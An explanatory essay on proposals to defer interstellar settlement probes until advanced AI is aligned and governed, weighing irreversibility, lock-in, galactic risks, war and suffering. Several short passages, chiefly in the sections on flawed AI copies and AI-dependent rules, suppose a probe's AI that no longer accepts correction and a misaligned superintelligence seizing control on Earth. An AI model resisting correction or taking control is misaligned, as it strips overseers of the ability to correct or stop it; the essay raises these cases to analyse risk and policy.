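# Deferring space settlement until advanced AI is governed securely

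## What a deferral would restrict, and why AI raises the question now

A deferral is a temporary rule against launching settlement probes or seizing resources in space. It would last until stated conditions are met, usually that AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue the goals their designers or users intend, and that the main powers can coordinate. A settlement probe is an uncrewed craft meant to start an industry or a society at its destination, so a craft that only takes measurements does not count. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, his co-author at the research organisation Forethought, proposed that countries agree to send no settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time. They want the delay so that people can use superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) to work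 out how to govern settlement before it begins.

No settlement probe exists, and nobody has built a machine that could copy itself from raw rock. *Space governance*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the technology for people to travel beyond the Solar System does not exist either. The proposal would forbid something that no state or company can currently do, so accepting it would require little sacrifice now, but it is also easy to dismiss. How seriously to take it depends mostly on how soon someone could develop these technologies.

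### Four kinds of activity in space

Most activity in space happens in Earth orbit. More than 10,000 satellites were working in low Earth orbit by mid-2025. 80,000 Hours puts the price of launching a kilogram at under $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, compared with roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle. The Royal Society's *Space 2075* describes what cheap reusable launch might lead to, including large orbital factories that build spacecraft. A deferral would not need to restrict any of this, although such factories would be convenient places to launch settlement probes from.

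Mining the Moon and the asteroids raises a separate worry about power on Earth. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that industry elsewhere in the Solar System could eventually dwarf industry on Earth. A country or company that got there first might turn a temporary technical lead into lasting dominance without using force. They treat limits on such resource grabs separately from limits on leaving the Solar System. A 2015 United States law recognises private property rights in space resources, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also bears on the matter. A deferral that covers asteroids would therefore conflict with existing interests far more than one that covers only other stars.

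*Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) notes that humanity has already sent several scientific probes toward interstellar space, none of which will ever build anything. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) mentions Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to use a laser to push hundreds or thousands of tiny craft toward Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. Craft that light would fly past, send back data and keep going. A loosely worded deferral could restrict such craft by accident. MacAskill and Moorhouse write in one place about probes that settle space, and in another about requiring broad international consensus for extrasolar missions in general, which would include Starshot.

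The proposal is aimed at settlement probes, which would need to carry only information and enough machinery to start building, not living people.

### How a self-replicating probe would work

A self-replicating probe is a settlement probe that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them onward. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic, which Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, restate in a few lines. Suppose a machine B can build whatever its instructions describe. B can then build another B, but the offspring arrives without instructions and can't go on. The fix is to add a machine A that copies instructions, and to let the instructions I describe both machines:

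- I + A → I (a fresh copy of the instructions)
- I + B → A + B (a fresh copier and builder)
- together, I + A + B → I + A + B (a second complete set)

This shows that abstract machines can replicate in principle, but there is much less evidence for physical machines. The replicating robots that Hein and Baxter survey assemble copies of themselves from prefabricated parts, which falls far short of making them from ore.

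For an actual mission, the first step is departure. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, is 4.2 light-years away. Voyager 1 is leaving the Sun at 17 km/s, and at that speed the trip would take roughly 75,000 years. At a tenth of light speed it would take 42 years, plus some time for speeding up and slowing down. (The energy such speeds need is large enough to matter for whether anyone could launch unnoticed.)

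Estimates of how heavy the craft would be differ by a factor of millions. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no obvious reason why a "seed" for a civilization would have to weigh more than about ten grams. They compare it to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and contains the machinery to become an oak, and then a forest. They add that two grams of storage as dense as DNA could hold synaptic maps of a million people. Hein and Baxter estimated that a craft with computing power similar to a human brain's would weigh dozens to hundreds of tons if built between 2050 and 2060. The first figure is a guess about what physics permits, and the second extrapolates from 2018 computing hardware, so they don't strictly contradict each other. The earliest probes would presumably be nearer the heavy end.

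The craft must then survive the cruise. Nick Beckstead, who reviewed the feasibility of interstellar settlement in the 2010s while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found that hitting a one-milligram grain of salt at a tenth of light speed would release about as much energy as 100 kg of TNT. That is far less than the hydrogen bomb invoked in a popular objection, and shielding might cope with it. He was more concerned about whether the machinery would last, since few machines work for centuries and nobody has shown that a self-repairing craft could.

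The probe must stop on arrival, unlike a flyby craft. Hein and Baxter borrow an idea from science fiction, in which the first craft carries its own braking engine and then builds a beam station at the destination so that later arrivals don't need braking fuel.

Building the first factory looks like the hardest step. The probe has to find asteroids, comets or moons it can reach, work out what they contain, and adapt its own design to what is there. Hein and Baxter note that crude methods such as sintering (fusing powdered rock with heat) work on almost any material but make weaker parts, while pure metals and alloys need specialised processes. They also say that computer hardware is difficult to reproduce on site. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross told Beckstead that modern industry, with all that supports it, probably takes at least a billion people. But he thought settlement of the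 stars was likely if sufficiently advanced AI and robotics ever arrived.

Once a probe's factory works, it can build more probes, so the sender pays only for the first one. If every probe made one copy of itself per round, 37 rounds would turn a single probe into more than 100 billion, about the number of stars in a typical galaxy. Travel time would then limit the spread far more than manufacturing would.

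Self-replicating probes blur the boundary between science and settlement. One of Hein and Baxter's four types of probe, the "Philosopher", is an exploration craft that designs its own research programme and may build replicas to explore other stars. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) likewise treats probes for communicating or monitoring as compatible with self-replication. A rule could instead be based on how a probe replicates, whatever its purpose. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) distinguishes open-ended replication, replication within a fixed bound, and probes that don't replicate, on the ground that the danger of the first is no argument against the other two.

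### Why the probe would have to carry capable AI

A signal from Proxima takes 4.2 years to reach Earth, so a probe there would wait more than eight years for a reply. A probe building a factory around another star therefore can't stop in front of an unexpected obstacle and wait for instructions, as Mars rovers can.

Hein and Baxter argued in 2018 that the AI of the day would not be enough for interstellar missions. They scored an AI by its expected success across many environments and goals, weighted by likelihood, and claimed that a pre-trained system's score falls toward zero as its surroundings depart from those in its training data. They did not test this claim, and they had the image recognisers of the time in mind. Surveys at the time placed human-level general AI around the middle of this century, about when Hein and Baxter expected the first interstellar launches, so they thought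 the two subjects belonged together.

Language models have since become far more general than anything they had to work with, but the doubt remains. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), Ellery, who runs a research centre on self-replication at Carleton University in Canada, thinks language models suit the human social world better than the physical one, and he favours systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. He also says that a probe's AI must be capable enough to run it but constrained enough to do no harm. Hein and Baxter left open the sharper question of how anyone can be sure that an AI able to rewrite its own goals won't take harmful actions. On Earth, operators can at least try to switch off a faulty system, but nobody could do that to a probe several light-years away. Whoever launches one is betting that its AI is aligned,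 with very little chance to correct a mistake.

### From centuries to decades

People who study starships have often assumed a long wait. Centauri Dreams' *Infrastructure and the Interstellar Probe* describes the older view that a fusion-powered probe must wait for an economy that spans the Solar System and can extract helium-3 fuel from planets like Uranus. Ellery cites an estimate of a few hundred to a few thousand years between a civilization's first radio signals and its first interstellar flight. He disagrees with it because he regards self-replication as a near-term technology and expects practical interstellar propulsion within about half a century.

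MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a shorter wait for a different reason. They expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI automates research, including research on AI, and technical progress speeds up sharply. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. By their early-2025 figures, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about 10-fold a year and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold, so the effective number of AI researchers could grow about 25-fold a year. Once AI contributed as much to research as humans, total research effort would rise sharply.

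More effort doesn't turn into progress one for one, and they model the loss with a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 reflects researchers duplicating each other's work, and −2.4 reflects ideas getting harder to find. To make technology grow ten times faster, effort has to jump about 21.5-fold at once and then rise 40% a year to sustain that pace, a total increase of roughly 600-fold over ten years. In the paper's conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. Robots that build factories that build more robots would then expand industry at a similar pace, first on Earth and later in space.

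If settlement probes are two centuries away at the old pace of progress, they are twenty years away at ten times that pace. 80,000 Hours draws a similar contrast between settlement that spreads slowly over a century or more and an "explosive" launch of many replicating probes at once.

The main question is whether thinking can replace experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit in a footnote that if the remaining research is mostly tests that must run one after another, even a ten-million-fold increase in effort only just passes the tenfold mark, and the case is no longer clear if ideas also get harder to find. Settlement probes seem to be a hard case for their argument. Clever design can save some trials, but a machine that must run for 42 years with nobody to repair it is hard to test quickly.

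MacAskill and Moorhouse's evidence on AI also dates from early 2025, and newer evidence points both ways. They cited a doubling time of about seven months for the length of task that AI can complete. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 89 days since 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put it at about four months, using a stricter success rate. Anthropic, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, said that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) claimed an automated "research intern" that handles well-defined tasks of a few days, and set a target of March 2028 for an automated researcher.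 Independent evidence is more mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents unpublished research questions; the agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Forecasts also vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median expert date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, using a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives this century, although the institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from mid-2030, when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, to October 2032 by July 2026.

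Governments have decades to negotiate if the slow forecasters are right, but they may have very little time if the fast ones are, because treaties take years to agree and AI may not shorten that much. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by around 2027, based mostly on private correspondence with senior international civil servants. They thought a clause on missions beyond the Solar System might pass without objection because so few people currently care about it. 80,000 Hours similarly suggests that states may find it easier to make concessions over other stars than over asteroid mining, because they discount the far future heavily, though it is unsure whether this holds in practice. If that is right, agreement is easier only while governments believe the launches are far off. An intelligence explosion would end that period, because a government that expects to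 launch within ten years has something to lose by signing.

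## Why an early launch might be impossible to undo

A deferral is worth negotiating in advance mainly if nobody could correct a bad launch afterwards. That depends first on the probe's speed.

### Chasing a probe

Suppose a probe leaves at speed v and a pursuer sets off T years later at a higher speed u. The probe has a head start of vT, and the pursuer closes the gap at a rate of u − v, so by Earth's clocks it catches up after

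t = vT / (u − v)

years of travel. Let the pursuer leave ten years late. If the probe travels at half the speed of light (0.5c) and the pursuer at 0.9c, the chase takes 12.5 years and ends about 11 light-years from home. If the probe travels at 0.99c and the pursuer at 0.999c, the chase takes 1,100 years. Better engines would hardly shorten it, since even a radio message telling the probe to stop would need 990 years to reach it.

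People have much more time to overtake a slow probe. A probe travelling at 0.1c needs 42 years to reach Proxima, so a pursuer at 0.5c could leave 33 years later and still get there first. A pursuer at 0.999c would have to leave within two weeks of a 0.99c probe to reach Proxima before it.

Starship designers have long known that a later, better-equipped probe could overtake an earlier one, but they thought of this as a nuisance. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) describes the worry that this will happen to every probe, and adds that it will eventually stop happening. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) explains that this is because speeds can't keep doubling as they approach the speed of light. For a policy of deferring settlement, overtaking is useful because it offers a second chance after a mistaken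 early launch. That chance mostly disappears once probes travel close to the speed of light.

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone, then a PhD student, called for a ban on interstellar travel until people have solved the problem of governing a galaxy. But he accepts that an early launch may be possible to undo. He thinks a mission sent in the next couple of decades would be slow, and that later craft could probably catch it and invite the settlers to join whatever system of government had emerged by then.

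The launches that nobody could undo are the fast ones, which probably won't come first. But a slow launch could also become hard to undo, because a probe that settles somewhere can become a base for fast ones. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) found that expanding nearby at low speed, to gather resources for going far at high speed, is an effective strategy. A faster probe that catches up with a slow one may also be unable to stop it, particularly if the slow one has already landed and copied itself. However, Sandberg also found that when two groups can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources can pre-empt the other completely. A small group's early, slow launch therefore looks recoverable, provided that a stronger group notices it and cares.

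### Ownership and values that never change

Some settlements might last unchanged even if others could reach them. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) is about events this century that could shape civilization for as long as it lasts. He argues that technology could remove the causes of past change, which were that rulers died, they couldn't choose the next generation's values, and inventions or foreign conquest upset their plans. This is his reply to the usual objection that the effects of any decision fade over very long periods, which history seems to support.

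He is uneasy with the term "lock-in" because it suggests a state that nobody is able to leave. In many of the cases that worry him, the people in charge could change course but never do. He therefore borrows a looser definition from *AGI and lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome before then and much less afterwards.

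The clearest mechanism involves AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks). A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places. If a successor AGI seemed to drift, the power could reload the original and compare the two. MacAskill likens this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on what the US Constitution means. A regime would not need all of this at the start. If it could secure itself for ten years, it might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty.

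If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds it first can hold it indefinitely. Under a first-come rule, the groups that happened to be powerful when settlement began would keep nearly all resources. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, and even a carefully designed allocation could rest on a moral mistake. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion, because sending small craft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total output, and nobody could catch them. The essay *How to make the future better* suggests delaying widespread settlement to keep options open.

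Whether an early launch could be undone depends heavily on whether defenders in space would have a lasting advantage over attackers. MacAskill points out that past periods when defenders had the upper hand, such as the age of castles, all ended when somebody invented a better way to attack. He thinks technology might make the advantage permanent in space, but he does not claim to know, and he says he isn't confident that any of the lock-in events he describes will happen.

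A second problem is that most of his lock-in mechanisms also work on Earth. Neither an AGI-enforced constitution nor a ruler who never dies requires space probes. If one government came to dominate during the deferral, it could settle space on its own terms afterward. Waiting protects against lock-in only if power on Earth stays reasonably divided in the meantime, or if whoever holds it remains open to argument.

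### Copies of a flawed AI

Techniques that preserve good values would preserve bad ones equally well. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible to specify a wide range of goals in detail, and to build institutions that pursue them competently for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. Checking each copy against a stored original would catch copying errors but not an error in the original. If a probe's AI left Earth with a subtly wrong goal, every settlement descended from that probe would inherit it.

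Leaving out the check is also dangerous. In one scenario Stone collects, badly programmed replicators mutate over time and end up stripping the Solar System they came from.

MacAskill imagines probes that would build radio telescopes at their destination to receive further instructions from Earth. Corrections sent this way would help with an honest mistake in an AI that still accepts them, but not if the AI's flaw is that it no longer accepts correction.

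The timing in this argument is doubtful. An AI able to run a settlement would exist on Earth before anywhere else, and if it were badly misaligned, it might well take control there, leaving humans unable to enforce a deferral. Sharmake, one of Stone's commenters, expects a superintelligence to take over the world before humanity becomes spacefaring. The argument therefore applies to a narrower class of flaws, those that do little harm under supervision and appear only in unfamiliar conditions. Hein and Baxter's point about training data gives some reason to expect such flaws, but nobody knows how common or serious they would be.

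Still, a temporary rule fits this problem better than it fits the others. Researchers could use the time to look for the flaw, and fixing it once before launch would fix it in every later copy.

### Dangers that grow with the number of settlements

A common reason for settling space is that people on many worlds are harder to wipe out than people on one. Stone's essay is about galactic risks, which are events that could destroy the prospects of a spacefaring civilization however large it became. He rules out volcanic eruptions and nuclear war, which don't spread beyond a planet, and supernovae, which reach only nearby stars.

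The purest example among those that remain is vacuum decay. Physicists don't know whether the vacuum of space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, a violent enough event might tip a small region into a more stable one, and the change would spread outward at the speed of light, destroying all matter on the way. No warning could arrive ahead of it. Another candidate is strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Stone also includes self-replicating machines that somebody has built to find and kill civilizations. These are his guesses for the five entries he rates most likely to be possible:

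| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilization |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |

He gives each of the other five, which include time travel and collisions with other universes, a 10% chance of being possible. This figure is a placeholder where the physics is speculative, and he says a conservative one would be nearer 1%. He also assumes that his list covers less than half of the real dangers.

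The case for waiting is that small risks add up across many star systems. Let N be the number of settled systems and p the chance that any given one ever sets off an event that destroys the whole civilization, by accident or on purpose. If the systems are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN) when p is small. With ten billion systems (N = 10^10) and a one-in-a-billion chance for each (p = 10^−9), pN is 10, and the civilization has about a 0.005% chance of surviving.

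The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to Stone, offered a simple model of how this danger trades off against the value of having backup planets. Suppose that each century every planet has a 10% chance of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everybody. Survivors can resettle a dead planet, so civilization ends only if all the planets fail in the same century or one of them destroys the rest. The risk per century is about 10% with one planet and about 1% with two. It falls to a few in a million at around six planets, then rises to about 63% with a million planets. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but the shape of the curve doesn't depend much on them. He concluded that a galaxy of 100 billion settled systems might need to get its risk per system down to 0.00000000001% a century, and he wasn't sure it could.

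All this supposes that physics allows such events in the first place. Let q be the probability that it does. The chance of survival is then

(1 − q) + q × e^(−pN)

which can never fall below 1 − q, however many systems people settle. With N at ten billion, it comes out as follows:

| Chance per system (p) | Survival if such physics exists | Survival if q = 50% | Survival if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
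| 10^−9 | 0.005% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 5 × 10^−10 | 0.7% | 50.3% | 90.1% |
| 10^−10 | 37% | 68.4% | 93.7% |
| 10^−11 | 90% | 95.2% | 99.0% |

In the top row, the chance of survival depends almost entirely on q. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that such physics exists should expect a 90% chance of survival, though a 10% chance of losing a galaxy is still enormous. Stone said in the comments that the "probably" in his title meant just over 50%. Across the rows, small improvements in safety help very little. Halving p raises the chance of survival by a fraction of a percentage point, whereas cutting it a hundredfold removes nearly all of the avoidable risk.

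A deferral therefore helps only if it lowers p in nearly all later systems. If people wait a century and then settle the same ten billion systems in the same way, p and N stay the same. Even if the wait led to perfect safeguards, leaving a tenth of the systems outside them would still give pN = 1, and survival would be no better than 37% if the physics exists. To get p low enough, Ord suggested options such as settlements that contain only machines harvesting energy, or people who live in virtual worlds and cannot affect the outside. Stone wants a government that travels ahead of the settlers or alongside them, that nobody can overthrow, and that can see and stop every route to a catastrophe. He admits that this amounts to something like God and feels authoritarian. Waiting could also bring better physics, and if researchers learned that nobody can trigger these events, q would fall toward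 zero and this reason for deferral would disappear.

Critics questioned both q and p. Finnveden noted that the survey behind Stone's 50% for vacuum decay had asked whether such decay is possible in principle, and that respondents thought it much less likely that anybody could induce it. Stone answered that arbitrarily advanced technology can bring about anything that physics permits. Finnveden replied that physics can describe a black hole of 10^100 kg, but nobody could build one, since the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kg. Finnveden's objection seems right, so q should be well below the chance that the vacuum is unstable.

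Another commenter, Michael St Jules, suspected that Stone was treating the risks as more independent than they are. He compared the situation to repeatedly flipping a coin that is either fair or two-headed. After a long run of heads, the flipper should become confident that the coin is two-headed. Stone accepted the comparison but doubted that a civilization could ever tell a coin that always lands heads from one that does so 99.9999999% of the time.

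The assumption of independence can also fail in a helpful way. If every settlement runs the same well-tested AI, they will mostly behave alike, so ten billion systems are closer to one independent trial than to ten billion. But any flaw in the shared AI would be present in every settlement.

### Probes that outrun a catastrophe

Jelle Donders objected in the same comments that the difficulty of pursuit could instead protect against extinction. He expected probes to be leaving in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light by the time the risks from many settlements start to add up. If two probes separate at nearly twice the speed of light, no catastrophe in one place could ever reach both, and the risk of total extinction might fall to zero for good.

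His first version of the physics is wrong because speeds close to that of light don't simply add. Dan Keys calculated that two probes leaving in opposite directions at 0.7c each move apart at about 0.94c, so a signal from one can still reach the other. Keys added, citing a chatbot, that cosmic expansion would permanently separate them only after about 20 billion years.

A weaker version of the argument survives for a wave of vacuum decay, since the chase formula also applies there, with u set to the speed of light. If the wave starts at home 1,000 years after the probes have left at 0.99c, it needs another 99,000 years to reach them, and longer if they keep accelerating. Donders pictured civilization persisting as a thin shell that moves outward ahead of a growing dead zone and loses some of its lead whenever a probe stops to build. He thought that getting governance right before anybody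 can build self-replicating probes faster than about 0.5c was clearly good, but that it was much less clear whether people should keep waiting after that.

The probes that nobody can recall are also the ones most likely to escape a disaster. Whether the chance of escape matters more than the inability to recall them depends on what someone fears. Fast probes are insurance for someone who mainly wants some descendants of humanity to survive. They do much less for someone who cares about the number of good lives, since nearly all the settled volume would still be lost. They make matters worse if a flawed AI escapes.

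### War and suffering over great distances

Phil Torres, who now writes as Émile Torres, argued in a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures* that space settlement could lead to war, and summarised the argument for the science magazine Nautilus. Settlers on different worlds would diverge, slowly through natural selection and much faster by altering their own bodies and minds, until some could no longer understand each other or tell whether the others were conscious. Without trust, each side would arm itself in case of attack, and the other would see those arms as a threat. International relations theorists call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when every side wants peace.

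On Earth, people escape the dilemma by setting up a state with a monopoly on force, which Thomas Hobbes called Leviathan. Torres argued that no such state could work between the stars, because a message to the Gliese 581 system takes about 20 years to arrive and a ship at a quarter of the speed of light takes about 80. Deterrence would fail as well, because a victim among billions of civilizations might not know who had attacked it. A civilization might then attack first merely because it feared that a neighbour would one day attack it.

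The philosopher John Danaher laid out the argument premise by premise in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He pointed out that it shows at most that nobody can rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. He also thought that isolation would make war rarer, because Hobbes's trap depends on people competing for the same scarce things, and settlers would have little reason to care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. A crowded Earth seemed less safe to him.

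In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a formal reply to Torres, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argued that an attacker would have to send an expedition across light-years against defenders with far better information and supplies, who could destroy whatever the attacker wanted to steal. He thought billions of undefended stars would be easier to take. He regarded galaxy-destroying weapons as fantasy, since pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take about as much energy as turning 3,000 Suns entirely into radiation. He also objected that the argument that diversity leads to war would justify suppressing diversity on Earth, where enemies can reach each other far more easily.

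Ćirković is persuasive on plunder and conquest, but less so on pre-emptive attack. He expects postbiological beings to lose the aggression that evolution gave us, but fear and a working weapon are enough to create a security dilemma without aggression. His energy figure also doesn't apply to vacuum decay, which would not require that much energy, although he calls the claim that our vacuum is unstable pure speculation.

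The two sides disagree mostly about whether attack or defence wins in interstellar conflict. One argument for defence, from Finnveden, is that destroying something very distant means concentrating a lot of energy on a tiny target, and the defender can spoil the aim by moving the target unpredictably. Stone thinks attack always wins in the end, because an attacker can keep redesigning its weapons until one gets through. Nobody has studied the question seriously enough to settle it.

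MacAskill's worry about ownership and Torres's fears depend on opposite answers to whether attack or defence has the advantage in space. If defence does, whoever settles first keeps what they have, but wars are rare. If attack does, ownership is insecure and Torres's fears are reasonable. The two arguments can't both apply at full strength, so nobody should simply add them together. Aviel Parrack, commenting on Stone's essay, argued that governance matters in either case, because if defence has the advantage, outsiders also can't stop a settlement from torturing its inhabitants.

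Torres's argument doesn't quite support a deferral. Torres writes of settlement that "the longer the delay, the better", and the distances that rule out an interstellar police force will be the same in a thousand years, so anyone who accepts the whole argument should want a permanent ban. The argument supports a temporary ban only if waiting might produce a way of keeping the peace that doesn't depend on messages from home, such as AI supervisors travelling with the settlers.

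Space settlement could cause large-scale suffering even without war. Tomasik (2015), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, argued that settling space would probably increase total suffering even if humans stayed in control, for instance by spreading wild animals to other planets. Torres worried about vast simulations whose inhabitants are in agony. Ćirković objected that this counts the bad simulations and leaves out the good ones, and that animals would go on suffering on Earth if humans stayed home and died out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* shows how much the judgment depends on moral views, since people disagree about whether creating very many happy beings can make up for creating some miserable ones.

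Stone thinks the most likely motive for deliberately causing a galactic catastrophe would be to end suffering on that scale. If so, preventing such suffering would also lower p. Despite his pessimism, Tomasik advised against opposing other people's hopes of going to space and recommended working to make settlement go well if it happens. A deferral would serve that aim if the condition for ending it covered how settlers may treat the minds they create, but most of the arguments for waiting barely address this.

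## What the proposals would forbid, when and for whom

Writers who want to slow space settlement have proposed different rules. Most would restrict only launches toward other stars, but one would also restrict missiles that armies own today. Some rules would apply from the start and others only after a warning sign. Few of the writers say who could give permission to leave.

### Rules for leaving the Solar System

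MacAskill's proposal in *How to make the future better* comes closest to treaty language. It suggests that new laws or treaties could require international agreement for travel beyond the Solar System and for any claim to own resources there. Alternatively, they could allow such travel only after verification that it is for science and not for acquiring resources.

MacAskill puts both versions in one sentence, but they would work very differently. Under the first, a telescope sent to Alpha Centauri needs the same international agreement as a settlement probe, and a settlement probe that gets the agreement can go. Under the second, the telescope needs only an inspection, but no settlement probe can leave, because the clause includes no way to approve one. A workable clause would presumably combine the two, requiring only an inspection for scientific missions and international agreement for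 everything else.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has no exemption for scientific missions. It would permit missions beyond the Solar System "only with a high degree of international consensus", but doesn't specify how high. Unanimity would give every state a veto. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had an independent 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is about 1 in 20,000. Real governments influence each other, so the odds would be better than that, but one holdout could still demand concessions in return for its consent. A two-thirds majority would remove the veto but would let countries without rockets outvote those with them, and the countries with rockets might then refuse to sign.

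Stone would ban interstellar travel until people have worked out how to govern a galaxy, so permission would depend on a government that doesn't exist yet.

Caleb Peppiatt, a philosopher and AI governance researcher, wrote *The Case Against The Stars* (2026) during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering. He argues that people should not start "effectively irreversible" colonisation until someone has demonstrated robust safeguards against suffering. He counts three kinds of act as irreversible: sending self-replicating probes, founding independent colonies that can expand further, and sending microbes to seed life around other stars. He leaves settlement within the Solar System open because he thinks people may be able to govern it more reliably.

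This wording matters for microbes. A capsule of bacteria contains no factory and involves no claim to territory, so its sender could present it as an experiment and pass a test designed to catch resource grabs. But it might start an ecosystem full of suffering animals, and nobody could stop it. Peppiatt's rule covers the capsule and also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to launch.

### Rules that depend on slowing AI

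In July 2026 the forecasters at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario they recommend rather than predict. It would defer space settlement mainly by deferring the AI needed for it. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

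The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, outlines it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments locate about 98.5% of all AI chips and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They then raise the permitted level of AI together, and pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. AI-assisted economic growth happens only in zones that all parties monitor. Once everyone is very sure that the AIs are aligned, perhaps around 2040, people build superintelligence, which helps governments decide what to do with the stars.

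This plan hardly needs a separate ban on launches in its early years if settlement probes must carry very capable AI, because whoever controls that AI also controls the probes. But the deferral then lasts only as long as the AI agreement. Alexander thinks such an arms-control deal would probably collapse if it had to last fifty years, and the group estimates that a cheater using the hidden 1.5% of chips would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. So the deferral is time-limited, at least until aligned AI takes over enforcement. After that, Alexander would be content to wait until 2100 if the AIs asked for the time.

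The scenario's supplement on space governance mostly concerns who would own what afterwards. Alexander says the team kept this material out of the main text because they feared that policymakers in Washington would balk at auctions for galaxies. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* criticises the plan, which gives people claims to space resources that they can sell. The supplement floats a waiting period before anyone may sell, and a staged release of 10% of resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. The critic compares the scheme to the privatisation of Soviet industry, in which ordinary Russians sold their shares cheaply and a few people gained control within a decade. The critic would prefer to make the shares unsellable, or to allocate only the first 1,000 light-years now and let later generations decide about each further shell.

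A staged release works only if something stops the early owners from taking what hasn't yet been released. The supplement suggests that every probe sent to colonise another star should carry a "nightwatchman", an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that keeps the colony from seizing other people's resources. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this into a full proposal. The nightwatchman would always be stronger than the colony and would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. It would also block attempts to destroy the universe or create suffering on an astronomical scale, but otherwise leave the settlers alone. Launches might have to wait until people had thought carefully about its rules, and perhaps until technology was nearly mature, so that the designers knew which dangers to guard against.

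This would replace a temporary ban with a near-permanent condition on every launch, though the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once cosmic expansion had carried the settled galaxies out of each other's reach. Forethought acknowledges several drawbacks. If people got the rules wrong, they might be stuck with them. Identical nightwatchmen could all share one fatal bug, but using many designs would make it more likely that at least one fails. The nightwatchmen might also have to watch every large industrial site in a system. The proposal's proponents would probably oppose it if nobody could guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code.

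### Deudney's wider restraint

The political scientist Daniel Deudney asks for much more in his book *Dark Skies* (2020). He wants people to give up colonising and militarising space, including the Solar System, but keep the uses that help Earth, such as environmental monitoring. According to a review in *Boston Review*, Deudney regards the intercontinental ballistic missile as "the quintessential space weapon". It crosses space at about 10,000 miles per hour and reaches its target in under half an hour. He thinks the space age has already made nuclear war more likely.

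His argument doesn't depend on any forecast about AI, so someone who expects no intelligence explosion this century could still accept it. Governments would find it much harder to accept, because it would affect their existing arsenals as well as craft that nobody can build yet.

| Proposal | What it restricts | When it starts | Who could approve a launch | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
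| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Missions beyond the Solar System; separately, resource grabs within it | On agreement, or after a trigger | A broad international consensus | "At least temporarily" |
| *How to make the future better* | Travel and ownership beyond the Solar System, perhaps with verified science exempt | On agreement, or after a trigger | States, by international agreement | Perhaps 20 years, then renewal |
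| Stone's ban | Interstellar travel | Now | A government able to police a galaxy | Until such a government is ready |
| *AI 2040* | Superintelligence first, then unreleased space resources | When the US and China agree | Governments advised by aligned superintelligence | Until about 2040, then in stages |
| Forethought | Any probe without a nightwatchman | Before the first probe leaves | Whoever settles the nightwatchman's rules | Possibly until galaxies lose contact |
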